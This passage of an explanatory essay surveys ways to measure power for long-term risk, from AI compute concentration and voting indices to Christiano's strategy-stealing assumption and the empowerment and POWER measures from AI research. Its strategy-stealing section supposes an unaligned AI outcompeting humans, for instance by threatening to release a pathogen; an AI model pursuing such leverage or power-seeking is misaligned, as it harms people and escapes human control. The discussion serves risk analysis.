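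AI systems cannot run without computing hardware, and Stead and Hobbs consider unequal access to it one way AI could concentrate power. They report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. They also report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI computing capacity.

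Nvidia's 83% is its share of one quarter's sales revenue, not of all the chips in use. If Nvidia's chips cost twice as much as its rivals' for the same amount of computation, 83% of revenue would be only about 71% of the computation sold.

The figure for TSMC is similar to one from the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, who reported in 2021 that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips and South Korea had the other 8%. They counted factories by location rather than by owner. Location also matters, because a government can regulate or seize factories on its territory regardless of who owns them.

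The owner of a data centre does not always control how it is used. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing capacity to other companies, so an AI developer may decide what to train without owning the chips it uses. The owner could refuse to renew the contract, but until it ends the developer makes most of the choices.

Adding these shares together, as CINC does with people and steel, also makes no sense. AI developers need chip designs, factories and data centres, and extra data centres can't replace a missing factory. A company that controls nearly all of any one of these can delay everyone else. TSMC could probably delay much of the world's AI development by refusing orders, but it can't train a leading AI model with its factories. Its power is directed, because it is far better suited to stopping AI development than to deciding what developers build.

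For climate change, FJehn attributes more than half of cumulative emissions to the United States, the European Union and China, and reports that six countries hold 80% of fossil fuel reserves. Reserves are a better guide to who could cause further warming, because cumulative emissions only show who caused the warming so far.

### Whether a share of resources becomes a share of the future

A group that holds 99% of the relevant resources will not necessarily have 99% of the influence over the long-term future. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) examined what would have to be true for the group's share of influence to match its share of resources.

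The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no such strategy.

Christiano imagines that people control 99% of the world's resources and that an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with theirs, controls 1%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. Each group could then copy whatever strategy the AI uses. If copying works, all 100 parties are in the same position, so each should expect a hundredth of the long-run influence:

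$$E[\text{people's share}]=99\times\frac{1}{100}=99\%$$

The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain it a similar amount of flexible influence. The influence has to be flexible because people do not yet know what they will want in the distant future, whereas the AI may already have a fixed goal. The same reasoning would apply to a large alliance of states facing a small rival.

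An expected share of 99% could mean that people are certain to get 99% of the future, or that they have a 99% chance of getting all of it and a 1% chance of getting nothing. They lose very little in the first case, but face a 1% risk of an existential catastrophe in the second.

Much of Christiano's post is about how the assumption could fail. Most basically, people might not know how to build AI systems that are both highly capable and on their side. An unaligned AI could then plan better than anyone opposing it, and people could not copy its strategies even if they saw them. People also have bodies that can get ill, which an AI does not. For example, an AI could threaten to release a deadly pathogen, and people could not make the same threat in return.

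People may also care less than the AI does about the distant future. Christiano thinks this might give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. For example, suppose people start with 99% of resources and invest only a tenth of them, spending the rest on the present, while the AI invests everything. People's share of long-term investment then falls from 99% to 91%. A continuing difference in growth rates reduces their share far more. If people's resources grow by 2% a year and the AI's by 5%, the AI catches up from its 1% in about 160 years.

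In the comments, the computer scientist Wei Dai objected that even a one-time loss could be very serious. If people would conclude on reflection that they should have cared much more about the distant future, then by spending resources on the present they may have lost much of the universe's potential value. He also saw a conflict between keeping AI obedient and keeping it competitive. An AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than one that plans directly for what the user would want with better understanding, and unaligned AIs could exploit those mistakes.

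Christiano replied that a user need not direct every detail, and could tell the AI to acquire flexible influence and keep the user in control of it. Wei Dai answered that Christiano had described obedient AI as serving much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow wishes when arguing that the AI would be safe and on broad ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano said that the narrow examples described a step in training, and that the finished system would learn from an even more capable AI that could identify which resources were worth having. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it depends on a training method working as he hoped. He accepted that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and said that his post should probably include this failure.

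In a later talk, Carlsmith raises the possibility that the assumption fails even after people have learned to align AI. Actors who value only growth and power can put all their resources into further growth, so they may eventually outcompete actors who have to spend some of theirs on beauty or the prevention of suffering. He compares the value systems of the growth-focused actors to locusts. If he is right, a large initial share of resources gives lasting influence only to actors who are willing to behave like their most aggressive rival or can stop that rival from growing.

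An actor's 99% share of resources is a reasonable first guess at its share of long-term influence only if every actor can copy the others' strategies. This condition is more plausible for two similar states than for humans and AI systems.

### What an inventory leaves out

Many resources have no bearing on a given outcome, while a few that barely affect general indices of power matter a great deal. For example, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are authorised to keep the smallpox virus. Their virus stocks add almost nothing to either country's GDP and nothing to its CINC score, but they matter far more than steel production to an analyst studying pandemics. The analyst therefore needs a theory of how a catastrophe could happen before deciding which resources to count.

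Owners also need the skill to use what they have. FJehn describes a model by Sandberg and Nelson in which a would-be bioterrorist has to complete several difficult steps, including working out a method, testing it, scaling it up and evading capture. Resources help at every step, so their effects multiply. If there were five steps, an actor with a 90% chance of completing each would succeed 59% of the time, while one with a 30% chance at each would succeed about 0.2% of the time. It would take more than 200 of the weaker actors to match the expected successes of the stronger one. This is a good reason to watch actors with large resources, but money does not guarantee success at any step. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had considerable wealth and trained scientists, but when its members sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo building in 1993, they used a harmless vaccine strain.

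Aum also shows how hard it is to infer from an actor's weapons what it will do. In 1995 its members killed people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent, and existential risk researchers have often cited the group as one that wanted to kill everyone. Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the attack and, as FJehn reports, concluded that they expected others to cause a nuclear apocalypse and hoped to survive it and hold power in Japan. States can also lack the will to use their resources. The United States was far stronger than North Vietnam on every measure discussed here and had enough nuclear weapons to destroy it, but it withdrew because it was unwilling to accept what winning would have required.

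A group's resources give it less power if its members cannot agree on how to use them. The European Union is a major power in climate policy if counted as one actor, but most of its 27 governments are small or medium-sized powers if counted separately. The right choice depends on how reliably those governments act together, which emissions and GDP do not measure. Christiano's 99 groups face the same difficulty if they need to act jointly, for example to shut down the unaligned AI.

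Even a single ruler depends on cooperation, because soldiers can refuse to fight. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have historically relied on military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might turn against them. They worry that loyal AI systems could weaken this dependence by carrying out a leader's orders directly. The leader's weapons and money might then stay the same, but fewer people could prevent their use.

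## Measuring control over other agents' decisions

Since even rulers depend on cooperation, a measure of power also has to consider how far an actor determines what other people do. The best-known measure of this kind dates from 1957, when Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, expressed power-over as a difference between two probabilities. If w is something A might do and x is a possible response by B, the amount of A's power is

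$$M=\Pr(B\text{ does }x\mid A\text{ does }w)-\Pr(B\text{ does }x\mid A\text{ does not do }w)$$

Dahl imagines a student, Jones, who has a 0.01 chance of reading a book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance stays at 0.01, so M is 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 0.99, so M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. This value of M applies only to this threat and this book.

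Subtracting the second probability removes credit for things that would have happened anyway. A man who stands on an American street corner and commands drivers to keep right will see them all do it, but his M is 0. M can also be negative. Dahl mentions a common remark that Stalin's wishes pushed the American Congress in the opposite direction when it voted on foreign aid. Riker (1964) points out in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* that an actor who expects such a reaction can still exploit it by demanding the opposite of what he wants.

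Comparing two actors is harder. Dahl could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought it would be arbitrary to say who had more power, because no common scale combines the number of people, the kind of response and the change in probability. Weighting responses by their importance for the long-term future, as with Russell's intended effects, partly solves this problem. Lowering the chance that a captain fires a nuclear torpedo by 0.05 could then easily outweigh Dahl's power of 0.98 over Jones.

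### What power costs

M leaves out what A has to give up to get its way. Suppose two governments each want a neighbour to close a laboratory that experiments on dangerous pathogens, and each can raise the chance of closure from 0.1 to 0.9. One does it with a phone call and the other by paying $2 billion in compensation. M is 0.8 for both, but the second government can afford to do this far fewer times.

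In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining* (1962), the economist John Harsanyi argued that a measure of A's power over B needs to include what A gives up to use that power and what B would lose by refusing, as well as the change in B's behaviour. He called B's loss from refusing the strength of A's power.

The cost of refusing matters because B's wishes may change. Suppose the laboratory is worth $3 billion to the neighbour, and refusing to close it would mean losing $4 billion in trade. The neighbour would close it, just as it would if refusing cost $40 billion, so M might be the same in both cases. But if the laboratory later becomes worth $5 billion, only the larger penalty would still persuade the neighbour to close it. An actor who hopes to control others for decades therefore needs more strength than one would infer from M alone.

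### Decisions taken by vote

Dahl's formula also works when B is a committee and x is its decision. The number of votes an actor holds can then be a very poor guide to its power. Suppose a company's three shareholders must decide whether to sell a dangerous technology. Anna has 50 votes, Ben has 49 and Clara has 1, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass.

A voting power index is a number for how often an actor's vote decides the outcome under a given decision rule. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed one in 1954. Imagine that the shareholders come out in support of a proposal one at a time. The person whose votes bring the total to at least 51 is pivotal, and a voter's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal:

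$$SS_i=\frac{\text{orders in which } i \text{ is pivotal}}{n!}$$

With three voters there are 3! = 6 orders.

| Order | Running total | Pivotal voter |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, Ben, Clara | 50, 99, 100 | Ben |
| Anna, Clara, Ben | 50, 51, 100 | Clara |
| Ben, Anna, Clara | 49, 99, 100 | Anna |
| Ben, Clara, Anna | 49, 50, 100 | Anna |
| Clara, Anna, Ben | 1, 51, 100 | Anna |
| Clara, Ben, Anna | 1, 50, 100 | Anna |

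Anna's index is 4/6, and Ben and Clara have 1/6 each.

The index named after the lawyer John Banzhaf does not depend on the order in which members join a coalition. It is calculated by listing every winning coalition and counting how often each member is critical, meaning that the coalition would lose if that member left. Anna and Ben together have 99 votes, and Anna and Clara have 51. Both members of each pair are critical. If all three support the proposal, only Anna is critical, because she would still have a majority with either of the others. Anna is therefore critical three times, and Ben and Clara once each. Dividing by the total of five gives 3/5 for Anna and 1/5 each for Ben and Clara.

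Both indices give Clara, who has one vote, as much power as Ben, who has 49. Neither can pass anything without Anna, and either can give her a majority. If the company raised the threshold from 51 votes to 52, Clara would have no power and Ben would have as much as Anna. In *Voting Power*, Napel (2017) describes a council whose members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two of them can pass a proposal, so all three have equal power.

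Banzhaf's count is closely related to Dahl's measure. Suppose each shareholder votes by tossing a fair coin. If Anna votes yes, the proposal passes unless both of the others vote no, so its chance is 3/4. If she votes no, it can't pass. Her M over the company's decision is therefore 3/4. If Ben votes yes, the proposal's chance is 1/2, and if he votes no, it is 1/4, so his M is 1/4. Clara's is the same. Dividing each M by the sum of all three gives Banzhaf's 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines a voter's power as M, the difference between the proposal's chance when the voter says yes and its chance when the voter says no.

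The Shapley-Shubik index measures power over an outcome, which need not involve any power over the other voters. Riker considers three people who have equal chances of influencing an outcome but cannot influence one another. The index gives each of them a third of the power, while Dahl's measure, applied to each pair, gives them none.

Dividing by the sum also discards information about how often each voter is decisive. If three officers must all consent to a launch, each one's vote is decisive only when the other two consent, which happens a quarter of the time if they decide by coin toss. If two votes are enough, each officer is decisive half the time. Yet each has a one-third share of the power under either rule.

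The sociologist James Coleman distinguished the power to prevent a decision from the power to initiate one, and *Voting in the European Union* applies this distinction to member states. When all three officers must consent to a launch, only one of the eight possible combinations of votes leads to one, and any officer could stop it by switching. A given officer could cause a launch by switching in only one of the other seven. Each officer therefore has a power to prevent of 1 and a power to initiate of 1/7. If the danger is a launch, these two numbers are much more informative than assigning each officer a third of the power.

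### The Security Council

The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members, each with a veto, and ten elected members. A resolution needs nine votes. If every member votes yes or no, it passes when all five permanent members and at least four elected ones support it.

Under the Shapley-Shubik index, an elected member is pivotal only when it comes ninth, after all five permanent members and three elected ones. That happens in about 0.19% of orders, while each permanent member is pivotal in about 19.6%, a ratio of 105 to 1. *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*, from the popular mathematics site Gonit Sora, gives the same ratio.

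*Designing Stable Elections* (2020) calculates the Banzhaf power of members of the UN Security Council by counting the ways each member's vote can be decisive. An elected member's vote is decisive if all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes, which can happen in 84 ways. A permanent member's vote is decisive if the other four permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote yes, which can happen in 848 ways. Each permanent member therefore has 16.7% of the total voting power and each elected member 1.7%, a ratio of about 10 to 1. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) notes that the ten elected members together have slightly less power than one permanent member.

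Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, adds a third index, named after Deegan and Packel, which counts only winning coalitions that would lose if any member left. In the Council, each of these consists of all five permanent members and exactly four of the ten elected ones. The index divides the credit for each coalition equally among its members. A permanent member belongs to all of these coalitions and an elected member to 40% of them, so a permanent member scores only 2.5 times as high as an elected one. Abe warns that critics of a voting rule have an incentive to choose the index that makes power look most concentrated, while its supporters have an incentive to choose the one that makes power look least concentrated.

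The indices can even move in opposite directions after the same change. Before 1965 the Council had six elected members and needed seven votes. The enlargement to ten elected members reduced each one's power from 0.22% to 0.19% on the Shapley-Shubik index but increased it from 1.59% to 1.65% on the Banzhaf index.

The choice between the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik measures depends on what the voters are deciding. According to *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004), Banzhaf's approach measures a voter's influence over the outcome, while Shapley and Shubik had in mind a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide. Cabinet posts are such a prize. Humanity's survival, like peace, would benefit losers and outsiders too, so the Banzhaf approach is better for decisions about it.

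All three calculations omit abstention, which Felsenthal and Machover consider a serious misrepresentation of the Council. A permanent member can abstain and let a resolution pass without supporting it.

### Whether all coalitions are equally likely

The main objection to both classical indices is that they ignore which voters are friends and which are enemies. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) explains that the Shapley-Shubik index treats every order of voters as equally likely, while the Banzhaf index treats every combination of voters as equally likely. Suppose Anna and Ben hate each other and always vote on opposite sides, which no index based only on the company's rules can take into account. Clara then decides whether each proposal that Anna supports will pass, and Ben's 49 votes never help to pass anything.

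If Security Council members voted by tossing coins, about 2.6% of resolutions would pass. In practice, the Council adopts most of the drafts it votes on, because its members negotiate beforehand and rarely force a vote they expect to lose.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, used American and European election results to test the assumption that people vote as if tossing coins. If they did, an individual's chance of deciding an election would fall with the square root of the number of voters, so it would be ten times smaller in an electorate a hundred times larger. In the data it was closer to a hundred times smaller, because large elections are close less often than the assumption implies.

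This result bears on Lionel Penrose's proposal for a world assembly. Penrose, who in 1946 worked out essentially the measure that Banzhaf later reinvented, wanted each country's votes to be proportional to the square root of its electorate. A country with 100 million voters would get ten times as many votes as one with a million, which would give individuals in both countries equal influence if everyone voted at random. Gelman and colleagues conclude from evidence on real elections that votes proportional to population, a hundred to one in this case, are basically fair.

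Defenders reply that the indices measure the power a rule gives its voters before anyone knows the issues or alliances. Napel accepts that these measurements may help little in predicting a particular vote, but thinks they are useful for comparing rules or designing fair ones. Penrose argued that an elected representative's future decisions are so hard to predict that voting is much more random than it seems. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* provides some experimental support for the indices. Participants received blocks of votes and bargained in supervised chat rooms designed to keep out most political influences other than vote-trading. Two standard indices reflected the participants' power, while other indices and simple vote shares did not.

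Another response is to change the assumption. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) argues that the Shapley-Shubik index is preferable because the preferences of EU governments are similar rather than independent. To see the connection, suppose that Anna, Ben and Clara each favour a proposal with the same probability p, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Ben's vote is decisive when Anna says yes and Clara says no, which has probability p(1 − p). Averaged over all values of p, this probability is 1/6, which is Ben's Shapley-Shubik index.

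The defenders are right about constitutions, which may last for centuries and outlive every current alliance. But an analyst who wants to know who could prevent a war this year has to estimate how the actual members would vote. Only the extreme cases need no such estimate. A permanent member can veto a resolution however the others vote, and a member whose vote can never change the outcome has no voting power under any assumption.

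### Influence that leaves no vote behind

A person without a vote can sometimes decide the outcome. Suppose three ministers are choosing whether to ban a kind of research, license it or leave it unregulated, and each votes sincerely. The first prefers a ban, then licensing, then no regulation. The second prefers licensing, then no regulation, then a ban. The third prefers no regulation, then a ban, and puts licensing last because she expects it to be corrupt. In votes between two options, a ban beats licensing, licensing beats no regulation, and no regulation beats a ban, each by two to one.

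If the ministers vote on two options first and then vote between the winner and the third, a non-voting chair who picks the first pair can get any result. When the chair starts with licensing against no regulation, licensing wins and then loses to the ban. Starting with the ban against licensing produces no regulation, and starting with no regulation against the ban produces licensing. Any voting power index for the three ministers would leave out the chair. In the Security Council, the United States, Britain and France usually draft resolutions by informal custom, and the indices omit this advantage too.

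Control over agendas and control over desires, two of Lukes's dimensions of power, are hard to measure because there is often no dispute to record. If a government never proposes a treaty because it expects a veto, a researcher using Dahl's formula would have to estimate how likely the government would have been to propose it had it not expected one. To measure control over desires, the researcher would need to know what people would have wanted without years of influence.

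Researchers can occasionally compare people whom an actor tried to influence with similar people whom it did not. China introduced a new politics curriculum in different provinces in different years. Davide Cantoni and colleagues reported in 2017 that Peking University students who had studied it viewed China's system of government more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets than students who had studied the old one. This is good evidence that a government can shape opinion through schools, but the study covers only one curriculum and students at one elite university.

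Görlach and Motz (2023), in *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making*, propose a measure for negotiations, where an actor can get the result it wants without having influenced it. For example, three allies might have to respond to an attack. One wants war, another wants to do nothing, and the third wants a limited response. If they agree on a limited response, the third may have dominated the talks, or the other two may have compromised. Görlach and Motz therefore consider how much the outcome would change if one actor's preferences changed. If the response would have been the same even with a pacifist as the third ally, that ally got what it wanted by luck. Applying this method to real EU laws requires a statistical model of the bargaining, so the results depend on how accurate the model is. The method also doesn't explain where the preferences came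 from.

### Reputations, disputes and networks

Since researchers can rarely observe the alternative directly, they use more accessible evidence. One approach is to ask knowledgeable people who is powerful. In a well-known study of "Regional City", a pseudonym for a large city in the American South, the researcher asked local leaders to choose ten people from a list of forty to lead an imagined project that needed leaders almost everyone would accept. He concluded from the answers that a few people at the top made the key decisions, which a larger group then carried out.

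Dahl objected that the question did not distinguish between issues. The leaders might have named different people for local taxes, schools and attracting industry, which would mean that no single group was in charge. The problem is at least as serious for global risks, since an expert with great influence on pandemic policy may have none on nuclear weapons. Asking about reputations also misses people whose importance depends on unusual circumstances. Few Soviet officials would have named Arkhipov if asked in 1961 which men humanity's survival depended on.

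Researchers can instead examine who prevails in recorded disputes. Dahl, James March and David Nasatir studied 34 US senators who served continuously from early 1946 to late 1954, comparing them in pairs. They counted Senator George as more influential than Senator Knowland if the Senate passed more foreign policy bills when George was in favour and Knowland against than when Knowland was in favour and George against. The results roughly matched the senators' reputations, and George ranked highly on both foreign policy and taxation.

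The method has a serious weakness, which Dahl calls the problem of the chameleon. A senator who never tries to persuade anyone, but correctly guesses how the majority will vote and joins it, will rank at the top. So will one who always copies a powerful colleague. To exclude such people, the researchers would have needed to know what each senator did before the vote, and hardly any records of this exist. Since the Senate is so well documented, Dahl doubted that the data would be better for other institutions.

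A third kind of evidence is who is connected to whom. John Padgett and Christopher Ansell studied marriages, business dealings and other ties among the leading families of fifteenth-century Florence. The Medici were not the richest family, but many other families were linked only through them. Matthew Jackson later calculated that the Medici lay on about half of the shortest chains of marriage between other pairs of families, compared with about a tenth for the wealthier Strozzi. This position gave the Medici opportunities to pass on information, broker deals and keep their rivals apart.

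Dahl thought that A could not have power over B without some connection between them, so maps of connections help researchers rule out many supposed influences early. They are less useful for proving that influence exists. A minister may meet a lobbyist every week and ignore everything he says, and a map of their meetings would look the same if she did whatever he wanted.

### Leaders and the people they depend on

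A ruler's power consists largely of other people's obedience. The men who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so they formally commanded nearly all of the country's armed force. But officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the opposition, and the coup collapsed within three days.

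Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) to explain whose support a leader has to keep. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is about half of those who vote, or fewer under some electoral systems. In a one-party state with rigged elections, millions may belong to the selectorate while the winning coalition is a few hundred officials and generals.

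The size of the winning coalition affects how a leader buys support. A ruler with $1 billion a year to spend on support can give $1 million each to 1,000 supporters. If he needs 10 million supporters, he can give them only $100 each, and he will probably gain more support by paying for things everyone can use, such as roads and courts. On this theory, leaders with large coalitions provide more public goods because they have to, even if they are no more benevolent than dictators.

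The size of the selectorate affects how loyal the supporters are. Let W be the size of the winning coalition and S the size of the selectorate. A supporter who helps a challenger take power cannot be sure of keeping a place afterwards, because the new ruler may prefer other people. In the simplest version of the theory, the chance of a place is

$$\frac{W}{S}$$

If W is 1,000 and S is 100,000, the defector has only a 1% chance of continuing to receive $1 million a year. The existing ruler can therefore usually keep supporters loyal for much less than $1 million each and spend the rest on his own projects. If W is half of S, supporters have an even chance of belonging to the next coalition, so they are much harder to keep loyal.

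Rulers with a small coalition and a large selectorate should therefore have the most freedom to pursue their own aims, including those for the distant future. But they remain vulnerable to the few people they need. In 1957 most of Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet party's ruling Presidium tried to remove him, and he survived by appealing to the larger Central Committee. In 1964 his colleagues tried again, the Central Committee did not rescue him, and he lost office within days.

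The theory's statistical evidence is weaker than its logic. Researchers can't observe most winning coalitions, so Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues estimated coalition size from general features of a regime, such as whether it was military and how openly it chose its leader. These features overlap heavily with democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that most of the book's main findings about coalition size disappeared once the analysis controlled properly for democracy.

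The people who keep a leader in office may also differ from those who have to carry out a particular order. Khrushchev did not need Arkhipov's support to stay in power, but in October 1962 his control over one nuclear torpedo depended on Arkhipov and Savitsky, who were out of contact with Moscow.

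## Measuring the range of goals an actor can reach

Dahl's measure covers one response to one action, so a leader can score high for one order and low for the next. A goal-range measure scores an actor by how many different goals it could attain, and how reliably, regardless of which goals it actually has. Suppose Norland and Sudland both want to build a seed vault, and both could. If Norland could also build a pandemic warning system or a base on the Moon, and Sudland could build only the vault, Norland has more power by this measure, even though both will get what they want.

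The range of goals an actor can reach is a measure of its flexible power. This measure suits questions about the long-term future because governments change their aims many times in a century, and nobody knows what future people or AI systems will want. Most formal versions come from AI research, where people use them to predict what an artificial agent will seek or to design its objective.

### Empowerment

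In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that they called "empowerment". They treated the world as a communication channel. An agent sends a message by acting, and someone reads the message from what happens afterwards. *Empowerment* (2013) defines the measure as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors register later, which is the largest amount of information that could get through. If A is the action and S′ the later state,

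$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

Here I(A;S′) is mutual information, the amount by which seeing the later state reduces uncertainty about which action the agent took. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) over actions. These distributions are used only to calculate the score, and a real agent need not choose its actions at random.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that when each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results. A person who can walk into any of four rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, while a prisoner who ends up in the same cell whatever he does has 0 bits. Unreliable actions lower the score. Someone with two switches has 1 bit if the switches always work, but 0.53 bits if each has a 10% chance of doing what the other should.

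Empowerment requires no list of goals, but the analyst still has to decide which differences between outcomes matter. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this decision explicit by adding a "sensor" that selects the relevant parts of the future state. For humanity's future, an analyst could use a sensor that registers only whether humanity survives and how it governs itself. The soft-drink firm would then score zero, however many recipes it could choose from, but that score would depend on the analyst's judgment that recipes don't matter.

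With a less selective sensor, empowerment can be very misleading. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) remarks that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust is. It compares two machines that a person might use for three turns. The first is a switchboard with seven working switches, none of which affects any of the four things the person might want. On each turn the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives eight options per turn and an empowerment of 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. The second machine will carry out any one of the four goals on request. The person can get one of four goals on one of three turns, or none at all, which gives 13 possible courses of events and an empowerment of log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. The useless switchboard therefore scores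 more than twice as high as the helpful machine, and adding switches and turns widens the gap without limit.

Empowerment also doesn't depend on whether staff obey orders or reverse them. If a president's staff secretly do the opposite of whatever he orders, ordering war and ordering peace still lead to different results, so his empowerment is the same as with loyal staff. But whether he wants war or peace, he won't get it as long as he doesn't notice the reversal.

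Both examples are extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations in each. Every outcome was a possible goal, and no orders were scrambled. The ranking of situations by empowerment and the ranking by how well an agent could attain its goals had an average rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Empowerment is therefore only a rough guide to goal attainment, even in conditions that favour it.

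### POWER

Alexander Turner and his colleagues put goals back into the calculation in 2021, with a measure they wrote in capitals as POWER. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which gives every state of the world a number, and draw reward functions at random from a distribution D. For each one, they work out $V^*_R(s)$, the highest expected total reward that an agent could get starting from state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. POWER is the average over all the reward functions:

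$$\text{POWER}_D(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;E_{R\sim D}\bigl[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\bigr]$$

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The fraction at the front turns a total into an average per step. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), says the measure formalises power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and reports that it gives intuitive answers in some situations where empowerment does not.

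Suppose an agent can move to any of n final states and stay there, and the reward for each is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent will choose the best one, whose reward averages n/(n + 1). POWER is therefore 2/3 with two options, 4/5 with four and 8/9 with eight. Empowerment goes up by one bit each time the number of options doubles, but POWER goes up by less each time, because an agent with many options probably has a good one already.

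The result depends on the distribution D. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Christian Tarsney, 2025) shows how much with two situations, presented here with four possible futures. A government with a veto can rule out any one future, leaving the other three equally likely. A government with a boost can raise the chance of any one future to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. The table gives the best expected reward each government could get.

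| What the government wants | With the veto | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| One future is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One future is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Each future has a random worth between 0 and 1 | 3/5 | 3/5 |

A government that would accept any future except extinction should prefer the veto, while one that thinks only a single future is good should prefer the boost. If D gives each future an independent random value, the veto and the boost give exactly the same POWER, but a small shift in D towards either kind of goal would make one give more than the other. An analyst therefore has to decide how many futures are good before judging whether vetoes or boosts give more power over humanity's future.

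### Heitzig and Potham's measure

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed a measure based on the probability of attaining each goal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revised the measure and derived most of its form from axioms. Heitzig and Potham wanted an objective for AI systems that would protect human power, so their formulas describe people, but most of the steps would work for any actor.

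They begin with a person's capability to attain a single goal g. A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. The capability in state s is

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ satisfies } g\\ 0 & \text{if events have ended without } g\\ \gamma\,E[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor below 1. Capability is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. If the space agency has an 80% chance of deflecting an asteroid in ten years' time and γ is 0.99 per year, its capability is 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.72.

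The expectation depends on a model of what the person would do while pursuing the goal, including their mistakes, and of how everyone else would behave. A leader with excellent options but terrible judgment therefore scores badly. MichaelA and JustinShovelain would separate this leader's power from his intelligence, but this measure combines them.

Heitzig and Potham impose six axioms on capability. For instance, it must be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and it must rise when the prospects at the next step improve. These axioms narrow down the formula but still allow various transformed averages. Heitzig and Potham chose the discounted probability because it is the simplest, and they call this a pragmatic choice.

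The next step is to combine the capabilities for all of a person's possible goals into a score for individual power, measured in bits:

$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

The suggested value of the exponent ζ is 2. Leaving aside discounting and any goals already met, a person who can bring about any one of four outcomes with certainty has log₂(4 × 1²) = 2 bits of power. A person who can try for any one of eight outcomes, with a 50% chance of success, has log₂(8 × (1/2)²) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The second person can try for twice as many outcomes but has half as much power. If the exponent were 1, both would have 2 bits.

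At this stage the axioms do much more of the work.

| Axioms | Resulting form |
|---|---|
| It makes no difference which goal is which. More capability always means more power. A goal that two situations serve equally well doesn't affect their ranking. Unattainable goals add nothing. | An increasing function of a sum with one term per goal |
| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. | Each term rises faster and faster as capability grows |
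| Discounting every capability equally leaves rankings unchanged. | Each term is C raised to a power above 1 |
| Power over two unrelated matters is the sum of the power over each. | The sum goes inside a logarithm |

The most questionable axiom is the one about moving capability, which Heitzig and Potham call reliability preference. They defend it with the plausible claim that a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between two coin tosses. But the axiom also applies to a person who has a 50% chance of attaining each of two goals. If the chances change to 90% and 10%, the score rises from −1 bit to about −0.3 bits, which is odd for a measure of range because the person is now unlikely to attain one of the goals.

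Their main reason for setting ζ at 2 is symmetry. A person who can choose freely among k outcomes has log₂ k bits. If each outcome instead has a 1/k chance whatever the person does, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which equals −log₂ k only when ζ is 2. This symmetry is not evidence of how much people or institutions lose when their plans are unreliable.

### Adding up power across people and over time

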